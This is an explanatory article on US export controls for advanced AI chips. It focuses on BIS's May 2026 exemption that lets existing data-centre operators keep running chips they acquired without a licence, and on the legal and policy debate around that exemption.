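# Exemptions for existing data centres in AI chip export rules, and the problem of verifying who uses large clusters

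## How licences for AI chips work

The United States restricts foreign sales of the most powerful chips used for artificial intelligence (AI). A company that wants to send such chips to certain countries or customers must first get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the restrictions. BIS has changed the rules repeatedly since October 2022. Some of the changes affected data centres that had bought their chips lawfully, and BIS then had to decide whether those operators could keep the chips running, and for which customers.

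Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre near Kuala Lumpur with 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It bought them in 2024, when a sale to a Malaysian buyer needed no US licence. In 2026 it rents 1,000 of them to a software firm with an office in Malaysia and a parent company in Shenzhen. The firm's engineers log in over the internet, and the chips stay in the building. US law could apply because of the original sale, the chips' location in Malaysia, the firm's Chinese owner, or the work the firm does on the machines. BIS has used each of these grounds at some point, so the data centre's legal position depends on the date.

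### Export, reexport and transfer

The rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. They still apply to an item after it has left the United States. BIS's *Export* defines an export mainly as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". BIS's guidance for sellers abroad defines a reexport as a shipment of an item under the EAR from one foreign country to another, so the Malaysian company would be reexporting if it sent its chips to China. Since July 2025, anyone moving high-performance US AI chips out of or through Malaysia has also needed a Malaysian permit, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025).

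BIS's *Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines a transfer (in-country) as a change in who uses an item, or in what it is used for, within a single foreign country. If the operator sold some of its servers to the software firm without moving them, the sale would still be a transfer, and using the servers for a new purpose could be one too.

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make them. The EAR still apply to these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made goods that depend on US technology or software. In one enforcement case, recorded in BIS's *News and Updates*, the German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay about $36 million for sending sensors and automotive software, produced outside the United States, to the Chinese firm Huawei.

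### Destination, end user and end use

An exporter first finds the item's entry on the Commerce Control List. The most powerful AI chips fall under entry 3A090, computers containing them under 4A090, and certain other products containing them under paragraphs marked ".z". The exporter then looks up the destination country. A control on a destination applies to everyone there, whatever they intend to do with the item. BIS imposed one on AI chips for China in October 2022 and widened it to a longer list of countries a year later. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required a licence for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for recipients headquartered in the United States.

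Even when the destination country raises no difficulty, BIS tells exporters to check who will receive the item and what it is for. Some controls apply to particular end users. The best known is the Entity List, a published list of organisations to which exports need a licence. In 2020, a Chinese customer of Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, was added to the list. The customer's address and the machines it bought were the same as before, but exports to it now needed a licence. Applied Materials kept supplying it with ion implanters without one, sending the machines to a Korean subsidiary for assembly and from there to China. The shipments were worth about $126 million, and in February 2026 the company agreed to a penalty of twice that amount.

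An end-use control restricts an item because of what it will be used for. Under the October 2022 rules, for example, an exporter that knew its goods were bound for certain supercomputers needed a licence, even if it could otherwise sell them freely. Such a control depends heavily on what the seller knows or should have found out. It is also the hardest kind to check after delivery, because a chip can start a new task in seconds.

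### Why headquarters matter

A company in Shenzhen that cannot import H100s into China can easily set up a subsidiary in a country without restrictions and have them delivered there. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited credible public reports that Chinese companies had done this in a range of uncontrolled destinations.

By then, BIS had already acted against the practice with an interim final rule published in October 2023 and effective from 17 November (BIS 2023). The rule required a licence to send AI chips anywhere in the world if they were for an entity that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5". That group contains the countries under a US arms embargo: China, Russia, Iran and 19 others, by the count in the National Law Review (2026). Hong Kong counts as China here. If the Malaysian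 software firm belongs to a Singapore holding company, which in turn belongs to a Shenzhen company, the firm's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen and sending it chips requires a licence.

So the firm could not lawfully buy H100s without a licence, though the Malaysian company across the corridor could. Whether the firm could rent them was much less clear. The 2023 wording covered chips "for an entity" of the restricted kind, which could arguably include chips that a customer uses in someone else's data centre. A long-held BIS position weighed against that reading. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, traces the position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, which concluded that the EAR did not cover providing computing capacity. The customer receives results, but no hardware, software code or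 technology. Businesses acted on this position. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, and the National Law Review ties the rise to data centres in nearby countries serving Chinese customers.

### Permission, and the lack of a penalty

A company can end up free to ship chips on four quite different footings, and they do not protect it equally.

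A BIS licence covers stated goods, parties and uses, and anything outside that scope needs new permission. BIS publishes in advance how it will treat licence applications. Under the 2023 rule, it presumed that it would refuse licences for AI chips going to China and grant them for many other countries. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips for China to case-by-case review. An applicant now has to show, among other things, that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to US customers, that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product, and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, a condition that covers how the buyer runs its business after delivery.

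A licence exception is a permission written into the regulations. An exporter who meets its conditions can ship without applying for a licence, but bears the risk of misreading them. The 2023 rule created an exception for certain less powerful AI chips. It is called Notified Advanced Computing because the exporter may have to notify BIS before shipping.

Under advance approval, BIS vets a foreign company once, and suppliers can then ship to it under a general authorisation "instead of under multiple individual export licenses" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened such a scheme to data centres, but BIS abolished the scheme in November 2026. Since July 2026, a similar approval has let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies receive AI chips there without a licence.

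Last, BIS may leave a requirement in the regulations and announce that it will not enforce it. This protects exporters least, because they have no permission to export, only the agency's word that it will not bring a case. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence for AI chips going to almost any country. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters had to guess how much of it still applied. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a "lack of clarity" throughout that period. For example, the Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test from one section of the EAR to another, and it was unclear whether BIS had promised to stop enforcing that test as well. BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of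 License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, that the promise did not cover the test, because the test was older than the Diffusion Rule. The same guidance told bona fide data-centre operators that they need not stop using the chips they had, "until further notice from BIS". A company that had relied on a broad reading of the promise and sold chips to Chinese-owned buyers in Malaysia in the meantime was now exposed to enforcement.

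### The rules by date

BIS first restricted AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. It introduced the headquarters test and lengthened the list of countries on 17 November 2023, then introduced advance approval for data centres on 2 October 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. On 13 January 2026 BIS made case-by-case sales of the H200 to China possible, and on 31 May 2026 it confirmed the headquarters test and exempted existing operators. On 19 November 2026 it formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, added the five new countries, and used its remote-access rule to require licences for large-scale renting to restricted customers.

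For the data centre near Kuala Lumpur, the last of these dates changed two answers out of five.

| What happens | Term in the EAR | 18 November 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US supplier ships H100s to the Malaysian operator | Export | Licence required on paper; BIS did not enforce it | Licence required |
| A US supplier ships H100s to the Chinese-owned firm in Malaysia | Export | Licence required | Licence required |
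| The operator sends H100s to China | Reexport | Licence required | Licence required |
| The operator sells installed servers to the Chinese-owned firm | Transfer (in-country) | Licence required | Licence required |
| The operator rents out H100s to the Chinese-owned firm | Can be a transfer, if the end use changes | Disputed | Licence required above a set amount of computing power |

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now maintains that the phrase "for an entity" has covered some rentals since 2023, and has advised companies that read the phrase more narrowly to report themselves.

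### Measuring a chip

To set a limit on "an amount of computing power", BIS needs a unit that works for chips of different makes and generations. It uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Neural network computations consist largely of these operations. The factor of 2 reflects the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

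An H100 can perform at most 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, at 989.5 trillion operations per second, but its TPP is still 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. The formula includes the bit length so that a chip does not appear twice as powerful when it works with less precise numbers.

Newer chips score much higher. The National Law Review puts Nvidia's B200 at about 36,000 and its B300 at about 54,000, so one B300 counts for more than three H100s. A rack of 72 B300s comes to 3,888,000, about the same as 246 H100s. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual figures. For the 4,000 H100s near Kuala Lumpur it is about 63.3 million, of which the software firm's 1,000 chips account for 15.8 million. Because the formula uses the theoretical peak from the manufacturer's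 specifications, an idle chip counts for as much as a busy one, and TPP does not show how anyone has used the hardware.

### Why quantity matters

BIS worries about clusters, which are groups of chips joined by fast network links so that they can work on one problem. A single H100 chip poses little danger to national security. Training an AI model means feeding it huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. For the largest models, no single chip could hold the weights or finish training in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results.

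In the Diffusion Rule, BIS based its case for control on the argument that developers could not train frontier models without assembling enough chips. It wrote that leading developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and planned clusters many times larger still by the end of the 2020s. BIS therefore proposed to judge licence applications partly by the quantity of computing power involved, alongside the destination and the security measures the recipient accepted. The Diffusion Rule is no longer in force, but the November 2026 rule also measures computing power in aggregate TPP.

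The argument is strongest for training. Running a trained model for one user takes far fewer chips, and a buyer with a modest number of H100s can do a lot with a model someone else trained. Serving millions of users also takes large numbers of chips, which gives BIS some reason to count chips regardless of their use.

Licences cover individual shipments, which makes it hard to count the chips in a cluster. An exporter asks permission to send a shipment to a given customer on a given day, but a cluster grows over years, with chips from several suppliers, and its tenants change. The 4,000 chips in Malaysia might have arrived in twenty consignments. An official reviewing any one of them would have seen a couple of hundred chips going to an ordinary local company.

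## The May 2026 exemption for data centres already using restricted chips

BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 ended a year in which sellers had some reason to think that Chinese-owned buyers outside China could receive the most powerful AI chips without a licence. In the same guidance, BIS let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they already had. This existing-operator exemption is a single sentence with no end date.

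### How the gap arose

The headquarters test covers companies with a head office or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another restricted country. BIS first put the test in section 744.23 of the EAR, among the controls on end users and end uses. Under that section, a seller needed a licence only if it had "knowledge" that the chips were destined for such a company, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

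In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split the test in two. For the most powerful chips (paragraph ".a" of entry 3A090) and the servers containing them, BIS moved the requirement to section 742.6 and made it part of a worldwide licence requirement. Less powerful chips (paragraph ".b") remained subject to the old test in section 744.23.

Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler, who heads BIS, ordered enforcement officials not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. The press release that announced the order on 13 May 2025, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), did not mention the headquarters test.

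A seller could conclude that BIS had set aside everything the Diffusion Rule had put into the regulations. On that reading, the worldwide requirement no longer had any effect, and neither did the only provision that still covered ".a" chips for a Chinese-owned buyer in Malaysia. Oddly, the seller could then ship that buyer Nvidia's best chips without a licence but needed one to ship weaker chips. A more cautious seller would conclude that BIS had set aside only the requirements that were new in the Diffusion Rule, and that the 2023 test was still in force.

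Some lawyers took the cautious view from the start, so sellers had a warning, though not from BIS. In May 2025 Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* listed companies anywhere in the world with a parent in China among the buyers that still needed a licence.

Very little is known about what Chinese-owned companies bought in that year. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026), a news report from the day of the guidance, suggested that the best US chips might have been reaching Chinese AI firms' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year. It based this on the guidance itself and did not estimate how many chips were involved. The Commerce Department, Nvidia and AMD did not immediately respond to its questions. The evidence shows that the opening existed but not how many companies used it.

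### The GAO decision

The non-enforcement policy also had a legal weakness unrelated to Chinese buyers. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the policy fell under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject the rule through special procedures.

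The Commerce Department argued that the press release was only the first step towards repealing the Diffusion Rule and merely informed the public how BIS would use its discretion over enforcement. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final. But BIS had attached no draft, comment period or other procedure to the order not to enforce, which applied to every company under the Diffusion Rule. GAO therefore found that the order was itself a rule and that BIS had to submit it to Congress.

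GAO had previously let agencies relax or tighten enforcement without this step. When the Education Department gave student borrowers a year in which missed payments would not count as defaults, GAO saw only a temporary change in enforcement, because the payments stayed due and interest kept accruing. BIS, by contrast, had treated the Diffusion Rule as if it no longer existed. The Commerce Department had also told GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", and GAO took this as evidence that the change was substantive.

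The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and that no valid act excused companies from complying with it. Little changed in practice. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that GAO cannot force BIS to enforce a rule, though they thought GAO's decision had added to the confusion.

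BIS published the existing-operator exemption nineteen days after GAO's decision, and critics could object to it on the same ground. It is also an announcement made without notice or comment, and it changes what a whole class of companies can safely do. BIS could reply that the exemption is closer to the student-loan case, because the licence requirement stays in force and the relief is temporary.

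### General Prohibition 10

Operators needed relief because General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars dealing in an item known to be involved in an export violation. Suppose that in September 2025 a distributor in Singapore shipped 500 Nvidia B200s, without a licence, to a data-centre company in Malaysia whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen.

The distributor committed a violation by making the shipment, even if it did not know about the parent in Shenzhen. Hogan Lovells notes that BIS removed the knowledge requirement when it moved the test to section 742.6, so a seller of ".a" chips is now liable whether or not it knew who owned the buyer.

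According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), the missing authorisation "taints" the chips. Anyone who later exports, transfers, finances, services, repairs or uses them commits a further violation. BIS's exceptions for advanced chips do not cover these activities, because General Prohibition 10 requires a separate waiver.

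At this stage, the prohibition applies only to people who know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, whether or not they are American, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. If the Malaysian company learns that its chips came without a required licence, it breaks the rules by running them. An engineer who also knows this breaks the rules by repairing a server, as does a bank that knows and keeps financing the purchase.

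On the day it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, BIS also warned that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips had probably been made in breach of US rules, and that anyone using them anywhere in the world risked enforcement, including criminal penalties. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) concluded that data centres holding such chips would have to stop using them until the supplier confirmed that BIS had given permission, or until they obtained permission themselves. In October 2024, BIS had separately warned banks about financing such transactions.

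Until 31 May 2026 the Malaysian company could have argued that it knew of no violation, since it was unclear what BIS was enforcing. That argument became much weaker once BIS announced that the headquarters test had applied throughout. Without an exemption, the company would have had to switch off the chips.

### What BIS wrote on 31 May 2026

Most of the guidance concerns sellers, and BIS directed readers to its procedure for reporting their own violations. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* says the reference to self-disclosure may be a sign of closer enforcement and advises companies to review past sales. The exemption does not protect sellers, so the distributor in Singapore could face a penalty for shipping the 500 B200s while its customer continued to use them.

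The exemption covers operators of data centres, but BIS did not say who counts as an operator. Often one company owns the building, another owns the servers, and a third rents them out as a cloud service. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks "operator" could cover several types of business. "Bona fide", Latin for "in good faith", could describe a genuine data-centre business as opposed to a front for someone else, or a company that honestly believed it needed no licence. A real data-centre company that knew it was evading the rules would meet only the first definition.

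The exemption allows the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of the chips. It omits buying, selling, exporting and financing, which General Prohibition 10 also covers. A bank that lent money for the 500 B200s therefore has nothing in the text to rely on, although its borrower may keep running them. An outside maintenance firm is in a slightly better position because BIS named servicing, but the sentence addresses operators, and the firm is not one.

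Operators must be "otherwise engaged in activities consistent with the EAR". The word "otherwise" has to mean that BIS will overlook the missing licence, because the exemption would help nobody if it didn't. Any other violation of the EAR still counts against an operator. For example, an operator that let a customer train AI models for a Chinese military-intelligence agency could not claim the exemption for the chips involved.

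The condition has become harder to satisfy since BIS declared in November 2026 that the 2023 test had always covered some rentals. Holland & Knight reports that these are rentals in which a restricted-country company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of a data centre's total computing power. An operator that rented most of its chips to such a company in May 2026 may have thought this lawful, given BIS's older advice on cloud services, but on BIS's current view it may not have met the condition even then. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that BIS is applying its interpretation retroactively.

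The weakest part of the text is BIS's statement that operators need not stop "because of this guidance", which is narrower than a promise not to enforce General Prohibition 10 against them. The prohibition is in the regulations and applied before the guidance existed, so a strict reader could say that BIS waived nothing. But many operators learned from the guidance that their chips had arrived unlawfully, so BIS may have meant that they could disregard this new knowledge. Law firms cautiously favour the more generous reading. Hogan Lovells writes that the wording suggests the four activities would not breach General Prohibition 10, and Baker McKenzie writes, under the heading "Safe Harbor?", that it "seems to provide relief".

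The exemption lasts "until further notice from BIS". On 17 June BIS added a question and answer to the guidance, in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), but it dealt only with products. It confirmed that the guidance applies to ".a" chips and to servers and other items containing them. In September Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* still described the exemption as having no timeline. The November rule, which gives some data centres 90 days to obtain a licence, is the clearest further notice so far, but only for operators that rent out large amounts of computing power to restricted-country companies.

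### How the exemption differs from a licence or a grace period

Greenberg Traurig calls the exemption a "limited temporary reprieve", which is a good description. It is easy to confuse with three more familiar arrangements.

Regulators often give goods in transit a grace period. When the November rule took effect, shipments already on their way could proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The May guidance has no such provision. If a Chinese-owned buyer's chips were at sea on 31 May, the exemption did not cover their delivery, and by BIS's account the sale had already needed a licence before the ship left port.

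A grandfather clause lets people continue, often permanently, something that was lawful before a new rule prohibited it. BIS could not offer one without contradicting its position that there was no new rule and that unlicensed sales to restricted-country companies had been unlawful since November 2023. The exemption lets an operator keep using the chips but does not make the original sale lawful.

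With a licence, BIS knows who has the chips and can attach conditions. In its January 2026 rule on the H200 and similar chips, published in the Federal Register, BIS required Chinese buyers to screen their customers and capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to US customers. By contrast, operators relying on the May exemption did not have to apply, register or report how many chips they had, so BIS could not learn from the exemption how many operators were using it or for whom they were running the chips.

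### Hard cases

Repairs that leave the chips in place are the easiest case. Replacing a failed fan or power supply in the Malaysian data centre is servicing. If one of the B200s fails, the operator needs another chip, and supplying a new one is a new export or transfer. A Chinese-owned operator needs a licence for that, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS presumes it will refuse licences for direct sales to such companies, apart from a limited route for weaker chips going to China or Macau. A spare that was already on the shelf on 31 May is more likely to qualify for the exemption, since the operator may store chips and service servers. Sending the broken chip abroad for repair is harder to classify. The work is servicing, but the chip's return is an export or reexport, and BIS has not said which description governs.

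An operator that adds a rack bought after 31 May is not continuing an "ongoing use". Baker McKenzie advises operators to check their obligations again whenever they add capacity. If the rack was already in the warehouse, storing it is allowed, but switching it on for the first time might be a new use. BIS gave no cut-off date and did not say whether chips had to be running already. It also did not address operators that connect exempted chips to lawfully bought ones for the same job.

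New tenants raise a similar question, because the hardware stays the same while the people using it change. Baker McKenzie lists taking on new clients among the events that call for a new check. If the tenant is an ordinary Malaysian business, it would be hard to argue that the operator's use is no longer ongoing. If the tenant belongs to a Shenzhen company, the answer depends on how much it rents. The software firm in the earlier example rented 1,000 of 4,000 H100s, well short of the majority that BIS now says the 2023 test covered. But since 19 November, the amount of computing power has mattered as well as the share.

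If the operator sells the site, whether the exemption still applies may depend on how the parties structure the deal. A buyer that acquires the servers becomes their new end user, so the sale is a transfer. The operator might argue that the sale is "disposal", which in law can mean selling property as well as throwing it away. Even if that argument succeeds, the buyer would still be purchasing chips that it knows came without a licence, and buying is not among the four activities. If the buyer acquires the company instead, the company keeps its servers and may still be the operator that BIS meant to protect. BIS has not said whether the exemption survives a change of owner. A Malaysian operator bought by a Chinese group would be an especially difficult case, because having a Chinese ultimate parent could have prevented it from buying the chips in the first place.

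The text does not settle whether the exemption covers Chinese-owned operators, which is the most important case. The guidance is about sales to restricted-country companies, so an exemption that excluded all of them would leave out the operators most likely to have received chips in breach of the test. Hogan Lovells and Baker McKenzie both describe the beneficiaries as data centres that may have obtained chips without the required licence, and neither suggests that Chinese ownership disqualifies them. The exemption therefore probably covers a Chinese-owned operator running an ordinary data-centre business. BIS could still use "bona fide" to exclude a company set up in mid-2025 to buy chips for its parent, though it has published no criteria for distinguishing such a company from an ordinary operator.

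Joint ventures are harder still to classify, because it is unclear whether an operator owned half by a Chinese company and half by a Malaysian one has one ultimate parent, two or none. Baker McKenzie traces this question to the 2023 rule and notes that BIS did not resolve it in May. BIS referred in one place to "an ultimate parent company" and in another to "ultimate parent companies", which arguably prolonged the debate. If the Chinese shareholder does not count as an ultimate parent, the seller may not have needed a licence under the headquarters test, in which case the operator's ownership would not make the exemption necessary.

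## Why regulators let installed chips keep running

BIS did not explain the existing-operator exemption, but it had given its reasons in an earlier case. In May 2019 it put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List. Four days later it issued a temporary general licence, open to anyone who met its terms, so that existing Huawei networks and phones could keep working. BIS's *Temporary General License* (2019) set a limit of 90 days, but BIS extended it more than once. The last extension, in BIS's *Temporary General License* (2020), ran to 13 August 2020, about fifteen months after the licence was first issued.

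Most of the reasons for letting installed chips keep running come from BIS's account of the Huawei licence, its later rules or lawyers' interpretations of them. BIS has not said which of these reasons, if any, persuaded it in May 2026.

### Export law attaches to transfers

The Malaysian company that bought 4,000 H100s in 2024 needed no licence at the time. The EAR require permission to export, reexport or transfer an item, and a company that keeps using its chips as before, in the same racks, does none of these. If BIS later adds a licence requirement, it therefore applies to new shipments. On this argument, an exemption for lawfully bought chips only restates the law. BIS's older advice on cloud services rested on a similar premise.

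The best objection is that BIS now treats some changes of use as transfers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an operator whose chips arrived lawfully to obtain a licence if it later starts supplying significant amounts of computing power to restricted-country companies. BIS also applied this requirement to data centres that were already doing this before the rule came out, giving them 90 days to obtain a licence if they wished to continue. Such an operator may have served the same customer from the same racks since 2025, so it is hard to say what it has transferred.

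Defenders of the argument can reply that BIS has claimed a power over unchanged use without showing its source. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition these licences would lift. It also notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the agency's authority to cloud access, which has not become law.

Even if the reply succeeds, it applies only to chips that arrived lawfully. It does not help the Chinese-owned company in Malaysia that received 500 B200s without a licence, because General Prohibition 10 covers using such chips as well as transferring them.

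### Operators relied on official statements

The Chinese-owned company took delivery in September 2025, four months after BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and could have believed in good faith that the sale needed no licence. On this argument, an agency that makes an ambiguous announcement and settles its meaning a year later should not penalise people for what they did in between. Lawyers have made a similar complaint about BIS's claim that the 2023 rule always covered some rentals. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". BIS has not adopted the argument against penalties, but it acknowledged in its May guidance that it had received questions about whether the 2023 requirement was still in force, which gives the argument some support.

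One objection to the reliance argument is that careful companies had warning from law firms, and anyone spending millions of dollars on chips could have asked BIS first. Another is that the argument fits sellers better than operators, which seems to me to better explain what BIS did.

The distributor in Singapore had BIS's announcement when it had to decide whether the sale needed a licence. BIS's non-enforcement policy protected the customer but left the distributor open to enforcement. Holland & Knight (2026) warns exporters not to treat the policy as a "blanket safe harbor".

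A defender of the exemption could answer that the distributor has far less to lose, because it can report the shipment and negotiate a penalty, while a ban on use would immediately close the operator's business.

Reliance is a good reason to forgive past use and allow a period of adjustment, but it is little reason to allow use three years after BIS has cleared up the confusion. The law also gives operators little help. As BIS noted when it issued the Huawei licence, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual duties to give notice, invite comments and delay a rule's effective date.

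### BIS cannot switch off machines abroad

BIS officials have no power to enter a data centre near Kuala Lumpur and disconnect its chips. BIS has never given this as a reason for the exemption, but the sanction it chose in November 2026 suggests that it sees the problem. A data centre that keeps serving restricted-country companies without a licence will, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". This threatens the operator's next delivery but leaves the installed chips in place.

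BIS does have indirect ways to make installed chips harder to run. It can stop suppliers from sending spare parts, add the operator to the Entity List, and use General Prohibition 10 against the operator's bank and repair firm. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) also brought software keys under control, including keys that renew a licence to use hardware. If a machine needs a new key from its maker every year, BIS may be able to block the renewal. BIS can also put pressure on foreign governments. In November 2026 the Commerce Department said countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

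These measures work slowly and work best on operators that want to buy more US chips. A company set up to run one batch of chips for a Chinese parent would lose little if it were cut off from future supply. If it openly ignored an order to shut down, other operators would see how little BIS could do.

The argument explains why BIS might avoid ordering a shutdown, but not why it would promise to leave operators alone, since it could have said nothing. The promise mainly benefits operators that would have obeyed an order, along with their staff and lenders, and sparing them has to be justified by fairness or by the harm a shutdown would do.

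### Sudden cut-offs harm tenants and allies

BIS and the Commerce Department gave this reason openly in the Huawei case. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, said the licence would give operators "time to make other arrangements" and keep rural broadband networks running (Commerce Department, 2019). A year later, companies and trade associations told BIS that ending the licence would significantly harm them and their customers, particularly in the rural United States.

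If the Malaysian operator switched off its chips, a local bank or hospital that rented some of them would lose access to them, though it had no part in buying them.

Industry groups also worry about long-term trust in US suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on IFR* (2025) objected that the Diffusion Rule applied to older chips and servers "already deployed around the world" and risked undermining US leadership. The association represents chip companies, which lose sales when controls tighten, but a foreign government that fears a later shutdown does have a reason to consider Chinese suppliers. When it announced the November rule, BIS (2026) said the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. That aim is consistent with the industry's argument, though BIS did not connect it to installed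 chips.

Critics can answer that an ordinary tenant can move to another cloud provider, and that switching to Chinese chips is risky. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, the penalties BIS has threatened for using Huawei's Ascend chips include imprisonment and loss of export privileges. But moving to another provider takes time, and the warning about Ascend chips depends on the same limited ability to punish use abroad.

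General Prohibition 10 applies both to unlicensed Nvidia B200s and to Ascend chips made in breach of US rules, yet BIS reassured B200 users and threatened Ascend users. This may be partly because B200 operators could say they had relied on BIS's own announcement. BIS may also have wanted to keep data centres on US hardware.

### Operators with permission have less to hide

An operator that expects an order to shut down has reason to conceal its chips, whereas one allowed to keep running can answer questions, show its customer records and let inspectors in. BIS has not given this as a reason for the May exemption, but it has often asked for information in return for relief. Exporters using the Huawei licence had to write a certification statement before each shipment and keep it on file. The November rule's exception for US-headquartered recipients also depends on reports from their suppliers.

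The obvious objection to the May exemption is that it required nothing of operators. Coming forward could even hurt them, because an operator that wrote to BIS about its 500 B200s would create a record that it knew how the chips had arrived, and BIS could withdraw the exemption the following week.

BIS could fix this by making registration a condition of the exemption. An operator would then have to declare its chips or lose the exemption. But declaring them would be worthwhile only if the exemption lasted a reasonable time, and critics object to long exemptions.

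### How much computing an exemption allows

TPP measures how fast a chip can work, so it says nothing about how much work a cluster does over its life. For that, the calculation needs time and actual performance:

Operations delivered = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds in service

A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. Dividing by 16 bits gives a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, or 1.125 × 10¹⁸ operations per second for all 500 chips. The calculation assumes that the chips average 30% of this peak, because they are sometimes idle and often wait for data, and that they stay in service for five years. The table compares the full five years with two shorter permissions.

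| Length of permission | Share of a five-year life | Operations delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, the original term of the Huawei licence | 5% | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 451 days, the Huawei licence with its extensions | 25% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Five years, if BIS never ends the exemption | 100% | 5.3 × 10²⁵ |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Over five years the 500 chips could complete about five training runs of that size, each taking more than eleven months. A developer that needed a large model quickly would therefore not train it this way. It would more likely adapt models that others had trained and run them for customers. On the same assumptions, the 4,000 H100s would deliver about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations over the same period, and could finish a run of 10²⁵ in a little over three months.

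An old chip can still run a trained model, and developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same hardware. Defenders of exemptions can say that chips matter less as they age, since a B300 already has one and a half times the TPP of a B200. But even if the installed chips lasted only three years, they would deliver about 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, twelve times what a 90-day permission would allow.

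### Buying early and hiding the source

If buyers expect BIS to exempt whatever they have already installed, a rumour of new controls gives them a reason to order quickly. How serious this problem is depends on the exemption's design. For example, the Huawei licence covered network support only under contracts signed on or before 16 May 2019, the day the Entity List restrictions took effect. BIS announced the licence four days later, when it was too late to sign a contract in order to qualify.

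The May 2026 guidance has no such date. BIS could argue that it did not need one because, by its account, the requirement already applied, so nobody could have bought early to avoid it.

BIS did set a cutoff date in November, limiting its 90-day window to data centres that were serving restricted-country companies before the rule was published on 19 November. BIS had announced the rule on 15 November, so an operator had a few days to start a large rental and claim to be an existing supplier. The operator would gain little, because it must have a licence by 17 February 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that a pending application would not be enough.

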